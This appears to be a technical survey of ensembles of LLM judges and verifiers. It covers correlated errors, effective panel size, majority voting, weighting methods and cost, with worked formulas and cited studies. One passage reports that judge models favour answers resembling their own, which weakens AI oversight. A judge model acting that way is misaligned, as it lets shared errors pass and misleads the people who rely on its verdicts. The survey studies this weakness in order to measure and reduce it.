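Newer models don't seem to be more independent than Kohli's judges, which are no longer the strongest available. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three language-inference datasets. The panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine older judges. The formula implies a mean error correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's panel.

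Li and colleagues also calculated two other sizes for the panel, and these came out larger:

| What is measured | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, from right and wrong verdicts | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Number of people whose labels would match the human distribution equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Number of people whose labels would be equally diverse | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

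The number of effective votes depends only on whether each verdict is right. Suppose 60% of annotators choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third. A judge that picks either minority label is counted as wrong, even though one is three times as popular as the other. The measure in the middle row takes this difference into account. It compares the panel's vote shares with the annotators' and gives the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would match the annotators' shares equally well.

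The bottom row measures how many different ways the judges deviate from the annotators. It comes from a similar formula, with the mean squared correlation q in place of r:

n / (1 + (n − 1)q)

Squaring a correlation between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, which raises the count. If every pair among 32 judges had a correlation of 0.4, the ordinary formula would give 2.4 and the squared version 5.4. A high count from the squared version doesn't guarantee a good panel. Li and colleagues constructed a four-judge example in which this diversity measure rises by 14% while the panel's squared error rises by 25%. The effective votes are the relevant measure for getting one correct verdict, and the middle row is relevant for reproducing the spread of human opinion.

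All three measures level off as the panel grows, for the same reason. If v is the average variance of one judge's deviations and c is the average covariance between two judges, an average over m judges has variance

c + (v − c) / m

Adding judges shrinks the second term but does not change c. Averaging all 32 judges left 34% to 44% of the variance, whereas only 3% would remain if the deviations were uncorrelated. Doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would add only about 0.04 to 0.12 to the numbers in the middle row.

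Recalibration wouldn't remove much of the shared error. A constant bias towards particular labels accounted for 11% of the panel's squared error on MNLI, 5% on SNLI and almost none on AlphaNLI; the rest varied from item to item.

### Swapping out redundant judges

Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven judges with the highest individual accuracy, then tried every replacement of one or two members with others from the pool of 32. They did this on the three language-inference datasets and on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. For all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, they found a panel that was both more accurate and more diverse, by the squared measure, than the original.

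The table shows the panels of seven. One search was for the most diverse panel that was more accurate than the original, and the other was for the most accurate panel.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the top seven | Most diverse: accuracy, diversity | Most accurate: accuracy, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.2% | +0.2 points, +25% | +2.4 points, +19% |
| SNLI | 85.9% | +1.1 points, +52% | +2.7 points, +35% |
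| AlphaNLI | 93.9% | +0.1 points, +43% | +0.7 points, +38% |
| Toxic comments | 68.6% | +0.1 points, +42% | +0.8 points, +26% |

The search for diversity replaced judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. A mediocre judge can therefore add more to a panel than a strong one that makes the same errors as the other members.

The accuracy gains are probably too optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose the panels on the same items they used to score them. A panel of seven has 6,475 possible swaps, so some would score well by luck. A gain of 0.1 points is only one item in a thousand. The increases in diversity are much larger and harder to attribute to chance, but a developer should still confirm any chosen panel on new items.

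### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

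Models agreed more on their errors when they shared a developer or architecture, and also when they were more accurate. In the Helm regression, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 13. On the Hugging Face data, a shared architecture added about 8 points, a shared developer 7 and higher accuracy 5. The ten-company panel of Li and colleagues fits this pattern, since its newer models had more strongly correlated errors than Kohli's.

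Even two people who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than the random-picking baseline predicts, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. High agreement between models therefore doesn't prove that shared training data caused their errors, but whatever the cause, the panel is still wrong when its models fall for the same option.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Its measure of similarity has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each draws from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies as the original pair. Unlike a correlation of right and wrong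 answers, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine LLM judges mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Panel members should therefore differ from the model they are checking as well as from each other.

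Shared wrong answers also appear in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but this doesn't show that the panel had much knowledge that the vote missed, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

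An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On seven of those, at least 36 models gave the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong in some such cases.

### A simulation with independent blind spots

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, simulated a panel of verifiers whose blind spots were independent. The task was to sort inputs into ten classes. Each verifier's blind spot was a random region covering 70% of the inputs, where it accepted any answer. It checked answers properly outside that region. The panel accepted an answer only if every verifier did.

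The system accepted 76% of the wrong answers with one verifier and 40% with four. If the four verifiers had independent blind regions, each covering 70% of the wrong answers, the regions would all overlap on only 24% (0.7⁴). The remaining 16 percentage points came from verifiers that occasionally agreed with a wrong answer outside their blind regions. After eight rounds of retraining the model that produced the answers, the error rate among delivered answers fell from 25% to 14%. This took four verifier calls per answer.

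These figures depend on the simulation's design and don't predict what four real models would achieve. They also assume that any one verifier can reject an answer. If three verifiers with independent 70% blind regions took a majority vote instead, a wrong answer would fall in the blind regions of at least two of them 78% of the time, so voting would be worse than using one verifier. The same happens when a majority vote is taken over repeated calls to a judge that usually accepts a wrong answer.

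Rajput and colleagues also measured how often individual real models accept wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. On harder problems, it accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while two stronger verifiers accepted 5% and 9%. A better verifier can therefore remove many errors without a panel. However, one of the two, GPT-4.1, also rejected some correct answers, since it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

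### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver from 33 LLM judges and reward models, and report that the average correlation between two verifiers' scores was only 0.02 to 0.04. The panel studies found correlations ten times as high, but they measured correlations between errors. The Weaver figure compares raw scores without reference to the right answers, so the two results may not conflict.

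The difference is easiest to see with pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and two judges are each right with probability a, on correct and wrong responses alike. If their errors have correlation r, their verdicts have correlation

(2a − 1)² + 4a(1 − a)r

If two judges are each right 80% of the time, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.36 even when their errors are independent, because both usually give the correct verdict. With an error correlation of 0.4, the correlation between verdicts rises to 0.62. Good verifiers should therefore have correlated scores. Under these assumptions, if the verdicts had a correlation of 0.03 and the errors were independent, the judges would be right only about 59% of the time.

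The Weaver figure is probably also lower because Saad-Falcon and colleagues pooled the scores for all questions before computing the correlations. Many of their reward models learned only from comparisons between responses to the same question. That training doesn't fix the overall level of a model's scores, so the level can shift arbitrarily from question to question. If these shifts account for 90% of the variance in each model's scores and are uncorrelated between models, a correlation of 0.5 within questions becomes 0.05 in the pooled data.

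Their other results suggest that the verifiers did share errors. The gain from adding verifiers shrank as the ensemble grew, which they attribute to "correlated biases on hard examples".

The tasks and verifiers differ as well. Both Kohli and Li et al. mostly used short classification tasks, with many items on which people disagree, and tested only LLM judges. Weaver scored 100 responses to each question, mostly in mathematics and science, and included reward models trained on different data with different objectives. The errors in such a mixture may well be less correlated than those of a panel of general-purpose judges, but a low correlation between raw scores doesn't show that they are. Using questions with definite right answers doesn't seem to be enough to make judges' errors independent, since Kohli's judges had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench.

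### Measuring the overlap on your own items

A developer can measure the overlap directly with about 300 labelled items from the intended use, since Kohli's estimates became stable at 200 to 300 items. The labels should not come from models that might join the panel. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because GPT-4o and Claude had helped to label part of it.

The developer runs the current verifier once on every item, then makes three more runs: one with the same prompt, one with a reworded prompt, and one with a different model of similar accuracy. For each of these, the developer counts the items on which both it and the original run are wrong. If b is the share of items that both get wrong, and e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, the error correlation is

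r = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here is an invented result for 300 items, with 60 errors in the original run:

| Comparison run | Errors | Errors shared with the original run | Error correlation | Effective votes from five such runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 60 | 51 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Reworded prompt | 60 | 45 | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| Different model | 60 | 30 | 0.38 | 2.0 |

(The last column assumes that any two of the five runs would have the same correlation.)

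In this example, 51 of the 60 errors return when the same model receives the same prompt, so repeating the query would remove few of them. Rewording the prompt avoids six more errors, which could be chance. The different model avoids half of the original errors (with a standard error of about 6.5 points), so an ensemble is the most promising remedy. But the new model makes 30 errors of its own, and two votes can't settle a disagreement, so the developer also needs a third judge or informative scores.

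Even when the correlation is low, a different model can add more errors than it avoids. If the different model made 120 errors and shared 45 of them with the original run, the correlation would be 0.36, slightly lower than in the table. But that model would avoid only 15 of the original errors and add 75 new ones.

Calculating the correlation separately for correct and wrong responses is worthwhile when more labels are available, since judges may share false acceptances more than false rejections. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models this situation and shows that the correlations can change how many approvals a panel should require. The best threshold also depends on whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm.

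For verifiers that give scores, the developer can pair a correct and a wrong response to each question and count an error when the wrong response scores at least as high as the correct one. This compares scores only within a question, so it doesn't matter if a reward model gives generally higher scores on some questions than on others. A deterministic reward model doesn't need the repeat run with the same prompt, because it would make the same errors again.

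## Direct comparisons of more queries with more models

One score from each of several models is usually more reliable than the same number of scores from one model, as long as the models are about equally accurate. If one model is much better than the others, combining their scores by a simple vote or average often doesn't help and sometimes makes the results worse. Only a few experiments compare these approaches directly, and in the most direct one, the ensemble had help that a developer would not normally have.

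### Five prompts or five models

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared using more prompts with using more models while building Weaver, their system of 33 verifiers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote 100 answers to each question, and verifiers with 8 to 72 billion parameters chose among them. The best reward model and the best LLM judge each scored the answers with one prompt and then with five. The researchers also combined the five most accurate reward models, or the five most accurate judges. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer.

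| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 78.0% | 42.9% | 69.9% |
| Most common answer, no verifier | 83.0% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| Best reward model, one prompt | 94.4% | 58.4% | 81.8% |
| Best reward model, five prompts | 93.2% | 55.3% | 82.5% |
| Five reward models | 95.4% | 64.1% | 87.3% |
| Best LLM judge, one prompt | 90.2% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| Best LLM judge, five prompts | 88.1% | 57.2% | 80.8% |
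| Five LLM judges | 93.4% | 65.2% | 85.4% |

Five models beat five prompts in all six comparisons. On GPQA, using five prompts instead of one lowered the best reward model's result by 3.1 points, while combining five reward models beat that model's single-prompt result by 5.7 points. The smallest gain from five models over one model with one prompt was one point, or five questions, for reward models on MATH500, where there was little left to improve.

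The table and the text that accompanies it disagree. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that the extra prompts brought average gains of 0.8 points for the reward model and 1.1 for the judge, but the table shows average losses of 1.2 and 1.6 points. They also write that more models brought gains of 5.4 and 6.1 points. In the table, the gains are similar (5.3 and 6.0) when five models are compared with five prompts, but only 4.1 and 4.4 when they are compared with a single score from the best model. Either way, more models helped more than extra prompts, but it is unclear whether the extra prompts helped slightly or hurt slightly.

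A more serious problem is that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the correct answers to the test questions to pick both the five models and the best single model, so the comparison isn't simply biased towards the ensemble. This choice may also explain the losses from extra prompts. The best of many verifiers, like the best of many prompts, usually did well partly by luck on the test items, and changing the scores it gives removes some of that luck. Another likely reason for the reward models' losses is that most of them were trained without instructions, so an unfamiliar prompt may make their scores less accurate.

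### Picking the members without the answers

A developer without labelled data might pick reward models from a public leaderboard. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested this approach, and the top-ranked model did better alone than in an ensemble. The top reward model on RewardBench chose a correct answer 72.7% of the time, averaged over four datasets. An unweighted average of the top ten did so 69.1% of the time, which was worse than taking the most common answer without any verifier (72.2%). The ensemble beat the single model on one of the four datasets, MMLU College. In a version of the experiment with smaller models, the leaderboard's top model again beat the ten-model average, 55.7% to 53.9%.

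The choice of verifiers mattered more than their number. On MATH500, the leaderboard's top reward model chose correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the reward model that scored best against the answer key. Switching from the first to the second added 16 points, while going from the best reward model to the best five added one. A developer with some labelled questions should therefore use them to find good verifiers before adding more verifiers.

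*AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents handle risk, tested more recent judges on 243 labelled items. It compared all ten possible panels of three drawn from five judges. The two most accurate panels each combined a model from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google, while panels with two models from the same company ranked lower. This is weak evidence for combining models from different companies, because the set of items was small and the panels shared many of their members.

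### Five calls or five channels

In *VSTRESS*, an audit from September 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues compared calls to separately implemented verifiers, which they call channels, with the same number of calls to one verifier. Many ensemble studies lack this control. They picked channels whose errors overlapped little in their measurements, then tested them on other items.

| Calls | Balanced accuracy, all items | Items that receive a verdict | Accuracy on those items |
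|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.9% | 98% | 72% |
| Five calls to one verifier | 72.2% | 90% | 75% |
| Five low-dependence channels | 80.2% | 59% | 92% |
| Seven low-dependence channels | 80.7% | 55% | 93% |

Four extra calls to the same verifier added 0.4 points, far less than the margin of error of about 3 points. Five channels added 8.3 points with the same number of calls, and two more channels added another 0.5.

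The first column is a fair comparison because balanced accuracy covers every item. The last column is not, because the system gives a verdict only when the votes agree strongly enough, and the channels often disagree. With seven channels, the system gives a correct verdict on about 51% of all items and a wrong one on 4%, compared with 71% and 27% for a single call. Someone who can send the undecided items to a person may prefer seven channels, but someone who needs an automatic verdict on every item gains only 8.8 points of balanced accuracy.

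The repeated calls agreed with each other on most items but were wrong on a quarter of the items they decided. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same problem when models answer questions. A model's samples mostly agreed on 77% of the GPQA results, but 48% of those answers were wrong. Three Claude models and models from other companies also shared confident errors more often than expected by chance.

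Hu and colleagues also simulated how shared errors reduce the benefit of voting. They used five votes, each wrong about 36% of the time, and made the other four copy the first on a set share of the items. A majority vote gained 11.0 points when no votes were copied, 8.6 with copying on a quarter of the items, 6.0 on half, 3.0 on three quarters and 0 on all of them.

The real channels may differ in their prompts and software as well as their models, so the audit doesn't isolate the effect of different weights. Hu and colleagues also picked the channels for their low overlap, so the result indicates what a carefully chosen panel can do rather than what to expect from a typical one.

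### Juries that judge and juries that solve

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single judge with a jury of different models to grade generated text. Their work suggested that a jury of smaller models from different companies could be less biased than a single judge. In 2025, Lifshitz and colleagues proposed Multi-Agent Verification, which varies the questions as well as the models. Each verifier approves or rejects a response based on one aspect of it, and the method selects the response with the most approvals.

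Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested a version of Multi-Agent Verification in which Llama 3.3 70B, which had also written the answers, cast all the votes using different prompts. The method chose correctly about 71.5% of the time, slightly less often than taking the most common answer (72.2%). This result fits the poor results for five prompts, but the experiment is not a fair test of the original method, which can use several models.

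In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), each model in the jury solves the problem without seeing the candidate answers, and a candidate's score is the number of models that reached the same answer. A persuasive wrong solution therefore can't mislead the jury, but the method works only when a program can tell whether two answers match.

The biggest gain was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The most common answer among 32 samples from Qwen3-235B was correct on 43.3% of the problems, while a vote among four different models, with one answer each, was correct on 70.0%. Much of this gap probably arose because some of the four models were better than Qwen at these problems. When Liu compared panels with the same average accuracy, different models still beat repeated samples, but by a smaller margin of 12.5 to 16.7 points, or four or five problems.

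On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the same matched comparison gave small differences, between −0.8 and +3.6 points. Error correlations explain part of the contrast with AIME 2024, where the correlation was 0.76 between samples from one model and 0.41 between models from different families. On AIME 2025, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.56, so changing models reduced the correlation much less. On GPQA, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.46, but even the four-model vote was right only 36.9% of the time. If most models are wrong on most questions, there are few correct votes to count, even when their errors are more independent.

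Liu also had each method select from a fixed pool of 12 answers by Qwen3-235B, so no method could win by generating better answers. On 674 olympiad problems, the jury chose correctly 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for taking the most common answer in the pool and 62.2% for a single model scoring the answers. With so many problems, this is much stronger evidence than the AIME results. On GPQA, the jury beat the most common answer by only 2.6 points, which could be chance.

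The jury's result on AIME 2024 depended heavily on which models were in it. Removing Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Kimi-K2.5 lowered the four-model result from 70% to 50%, and removing Qwen or DeepSeek-V3.2 raised it to about 77%. These figures are rough because they come from 30 problems, but they suggest that Qwen and DeepSeek-V3.2 each made the jury less accurate. Liu acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

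### Panels that gained nothing

Some panels don't improve on their best member. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had LLM judges rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5, and 15 people had rated each speech. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings rank the speeches the same way and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

Combining three weak judges (GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) raised tau by 0.05, while combining all the judges with a tau above 0.5 had no effect. The weak judges each scored below 0.5, so their ensemble probably reached 0.55 at most, and one of the strong judges alone could have given a similar result. A likely explanation for the difference is that the weak judges made more errors that the others did not share, which averaging could remove, while the strong judges mostly made the same errors. Sternlicht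 and colleagues did not measure how much the judges' errors overlapped.

The style study by Jangra and colleagues had a similar result. GPT-4.1 alone identified the text closer in style to a reference 81.5% of the time. The best ensemble, which combined GPT-4.1 with two measures of word overlap and a model trained to represent style, reached 82.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. That ensemble also had two advantages it would not have in practice: its weights came from each member's accuracy on the test items, and it was chosen for reporting because it had the best result of the combinations tried.

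Ensembles of only LLM judges scored 78.6% with equal votes and 79.3% with weighted votes, both worse than GPT-4.1 alone. By contrast, combining four methods that used no LLM judge raised accuracy to 78.0%, from 73.3% for the best of the four. These methods were about equally accurate and worked in different ways, with some counting shared words and others comparing learned representations of style.

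A panel can also fail because its members agree with each other more than with the people they are supposed to match. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three inexpensive LLM judges with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The comparison covered about 5,000 verdicts that people had also given. Despite their different designs, the two kinds of model often made the same errors. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

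Rao and Callison-Burch then kept a decision model's confident verdicts and sent the doubtful ones to an LLM judge. This combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they used the human labels to set the confidence cut-off. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and every LLM judge gave lower ratings on average than people. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from grading conventions that nobody had explained to the judges. Averaging more judges cannot correct such errors, but a prompt with examples of human grades might.

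Sometimes judges disagree too rarely for a majority vote to change much. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), three judges from different companies checked whether 10,000 responses gave the right multiple-choice answer, and all three agreed on 97.7% of them. A majority vote could therefore have changed any one judge's verdict on at most 2.3% of the responses.

### When two weaker judges outvote a better one

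An ensemble can do worse than its best member. Suppose three judges decide by majority vote, one is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 items, the best judge gets 100 wrong, and the other two correctly outvote it on 49 of these. But they also wrongly outvote it on 81 of the 900 items it gets right. The ensemble corrects 49 errors and adds 81, so its accuracy is 86.8%.

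Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time are only slightly more accurate on average than this panel's judges (76.7%), but their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the vote would correct 128 of any one judge's errors and add 32 new ones.

In general, let a be the accuracy of the best judge and b and c the accuracies of the other two. With independent errors, the vote corrects a share (1 − a)bc of the items and spoils a share a(1 − b)(1 − c). The panel beats its best member if the first share is larger, which means that

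a / (1 − a) < [b / (1 − b)] × [c / (1 − c)]

Each fraction is a judge's odds of being right. A judge with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, so two equally accurate partners each need odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%.

| Accuracy of the best judge | Accuracy each partner must exceed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 60.4% |
| 80% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 75.0% |
| 95% | 81.3% |
| 99% | 90.9% |

In the style study, Qwen3-32B, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 had average accuracies of 60.7%, 75.5% and 81.5%. If their errors had been independent within each of the study's three types of test, a majority vote of the three would have been right about 80.9% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4.1 alone. The actual vote was right 78.6% of the time, probably because the judges shared some errors.

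Shared errors also shrink the gain when the judges are equally good. Liu models them by giving each question a difficulty that affects every member of the panel. Applied to three judges who are each right 80% of the time, with two possible verdicts, the model gives these results:

| Error correlation | Accuracy of the majority | Gain over one judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 9.6 points |
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 5.1 points |
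| 0.4 | 82.5% | 2.5 points |
| 0.6 | 81.0% | 1.0 points |
| 0.8 | 80.2% | 0.2 points |

The large panel studies found correlations of roughly 0.4 between judges. At that level, three equally good judges gain about 2.5 points, much less than independent judges would but more than repeated calls with a correlation of 0.8.

A developer with labelled items can compare a panel with its best judge without using the model or assuming independence. For a panel of three with yes-or-no verdicts, the developer only needs to count the items where the best judge is wrong and both partners are right, and the items where the best judge is right and both partners are wrong. The panel is more accurate than the best judge on the labelled items exactly when the first count is larger. If the counts are close, the developer needs more items before deciding.

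### How much noise the extra calls remove

Averaging reduces call noise equally well whether the scores come from one model or several. To compare the two remedies, let s be the variance of a model's systematic error, n the variance of its call noise, and ρ the correlation between the systematic errors of different models. If all the models have the same s and n, the error variance of an average over k scores is

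k calls to one model: s + n/k

one call to each of k models: s × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k + n/k

The noise term is the same in both, so the ensemble's advantage is

s(1 − ρ)(k − 1) / k

This depends on how large the systematic error is and how much of it the models share, but not on the noise. The table shows the formulas' results for five scores, a correlation of 0.4, and a total error variance of 1 for a single call.

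| Make-up of the error | Five calls to one model | One call to each of five models |
|---|---|---|
| 20% systematic, 80% noise | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 80% systematic, 20% noise | 0.84 | 0.46 |

In the noisy case, repeated calls already remove most of the error, and using different models adds little. If the other models are less accurate than the first, that small advantage can disappear. In the mostly systematic case, repeated calls barely help, but the ensemble cuts the variance by more than half.

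The comparison of five prompts with five models was close to the second case. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero and note that reward models are typically deterministic, so additional queries had little call noise to average out. The results might have been closer with judges as noisy as those Lail and Markham tested, which gained much more from extra calls.

An ensemble of k models therefore has the best chance of beating k calls to the best model if its members are similarly accurate, make different errors, and have little call noise. The first two conditions determine whether the ensemble does better. Call noise affects how much the choice matters, because when noise causes most of the error, a developer can get most of the benefit by calling one model repeatedly.

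### What each score costs

The same number of scores can cost different amounts. Lail and Markham got eight GPT-5.4 ratings for 5 times the price of one, because a single request covered all eight. This implies that reading the input makes up about 43% of the cost of one rating. Five ratings in one request would then cost about 3.3 times as much as one, while ratings from five different models at the same prices would cost 5 times as much, because each model has to read the input. The developer could get eight ratings from one model for the price of the five-model ensemble.

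Prices also vary between models. For the roughly 5,000 verdicts in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $1.80, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash $4.20 and Gemini 3.8 Flash $20.50. Adding the two cheaper judges to Gemini would raise the bill by 29%, while asking Gemini three times in separate requests would triple it. A mixed panel can therefore be the cheaper option, if the added judges are accurate enough that they don't wrongly outvote Gemini too often. Jev cost $0.06 for the same work, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the LLM judges' in 19 of 27 comparisons.

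Developers who run open-weight models themselves need enough memory for every member of an ensemble, whereas repeated queries use a model that is already loaded. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a machine with eight graphics processors for each 70-billion-parameter verifier. Discriminative reward models take less compute than judges of the same size because they generate no text, but they need a similar amount of memory.

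Adding judges to a panel soon brings smaller gains. In *AURA-Eval*, the chosen panel of three judges was right on 74.7% of the items where it reached a verdict, and all five judges together were right on 76.5%. The two extra judges required two thirds more calls, and the 1.8-point gain could be due to chance with so few items.

A panel doesn't have to call every member on every item. With three judges and yes-or-no verdicts, the third vote cannot change the result if the first two agree, so skipping it saves money. Two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time disagree on 32% of items, so the panel would need an average of 2.32 calls per item instead of 3. Liu used a similar rule with four models, asking two first and the others only if those two disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy with 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024, where the models disagreed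 more often.

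## How to combine verifiers of unequal quality

An unweighted average works well for verifiers that are about equally accurate. If their accuracy varies widely, giving the better ones more weight usually adds a few points. A developer can learn the weights from a few dozen labelled questions, or estimate them without labels from how often the verifiers agree. The best label-free methods do about as well as those that use labels in most tests, but they can fail badly when most verifiers make the same mistake.

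### What a plain average wastes

Saad-Falcon and colleagues designed Weaver, a system of 33 verifiers, to improve on a naive ensemble, which takes an unweighted average or vote. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer from 100 that Llama 3.3 70B wrote, averaged over four datasets.

| Method | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
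| Weaver's weighted combination | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Averaging the ten reward models gained only 0.7 points over taking the first answer. An unweighted average gives a verifier that ranks answers almost at random the same weight as a good one, and the success rates of Weaver's individual verifiers differed by around 30 points on each dataset.

The table overstates the benefit of weights, however, because the two ensembles contain different verifiers. An unweighted average of Weaver's full set reached 85.3% in another experiment by the same researchers, and 83.0% when Lee and colleagues recalculated it. Lee and colleagues also ran Weaver's published code and found several errors in the original table. On GPQA, Weaver scored 66.4% rather than 72.1%, which lowers its average to 86.2%. Weaver's weights and other adjustments therefore add about 3 points to a plain average of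 the same verifiers, and the other 14 points come from averaging a different set.

### Making scores comparable

Before combining verifiers, a developer has to put their scores on one scale. Suppose a reward model scores three answers 13, 11 and 2, and an LLM judge accepts only the second answer, giving 0, 1 and 0. The raw totals are 13, 12 and 2, so the first answer wins and the judge has no influence. Min–max normalisation subtracts a verifier's lowest score and divides by its range:

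s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)

The reward model's scores become 1, 0.82 and 0. The totals are now 1, 1.82 and 0, and the second answer wins.

A single extreme score can distort this normalisation. If the third answer had scored −200, the first two would be normalised to 1 and 0.99, and the reward model's preference between them would almost disappear. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe a more robust version, which maps the 5th percentile of a verifier's scores to 0 and the 95th to 1.

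For their naive ensemble, Lee and colleagues normalise the scores separately for each question, using the minimum and maximum among that question's answers. This removes the arbitrary shifts between questions that are common in reward models trained on comparisons. It suits best-of-N selection, which only compares answers to the same question. It is unsuitable for deciding whether to accept an answer at all, because the best of 100 wrong answers would still get a 1.

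### Discarding the weakest

A verifier that accepts 99% of answers provides little information when only half of them are correct. Weaver therefore drops some verifiers based on how often they accept answers. When between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, it drops any verifier that accepts fewer than 20% or more than 80% of them. When fewer than 20% are correct, it drops verifiers that accept more than 80%, and when more than 80% are correct, it drops those that accept fewer than 20%.

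In a test by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, dropping verifiers with extreme acceptance rates raised Weaver's average accuracy across four datasets from 79.4% to 85.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from GPQA, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. The other three datasets gained between 0.4 and 1.3 points. Dropping verifiers seems to matter most on hard questions, where more of them are close to useless.

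The researchers had already left out reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions. They therefore used labelled data to help choose the pool, even though Weaver itself uses few labels.

Keeping only the best few verifiers amounts to giving each a weight of one or zero. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the test answers to pick the best few, this selection beat the unweighted average of all the verifiers by 3.6 points on average. Learned weights beat the unweighted average by 7.8 points. Both figures are upper limits, because a developer wouldn't have the answers to the test questions.

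### Learning weights from labels

Logistic regression is the standard way to learn weights from labelled answers. It estimates the probability that an answer is correct as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ)))

where s₁ to sₘ are the scores from m verifiers. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels. Because it fits all the weights together, it can give a small weight to a verifier that mostly duplicates another.

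Naive Bayes counts how often each verifier accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then multiplies the evidence from all the verifiers as if their errors were independent. If two verifiers are nearly identical, it counts their shared evidence twice.

Both methods do badly with very few labels. With 1% of the data labelled, logistic regression chose a correct answer on MATH500 70.5% of the time and Naive Bayes 67.4%, while taking the first answer would have given 78.0%. On MMLU Pro, the corresponding figures were 72.1%, 60.2% and 69.9%. On MATH500, 1% of the data is five questions with 100 answers each. That gives 500 labels for learning 33 weights, but answers to the same question tend to be similar, so these labels are much less informative than 500 labels on unrelated answers would be.

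With more labels, logistic regression can outperform Weaver. Lee and colleagues labelled the answers to 5% of the MATH500 questions, or just 25 questions, and logistic regression then reached 96.2%, compared with Weaver's 93.4%. The two studies may have fitted the regression differently, but a developer who can label that many questions should try logistic regression before a more elaborate method.

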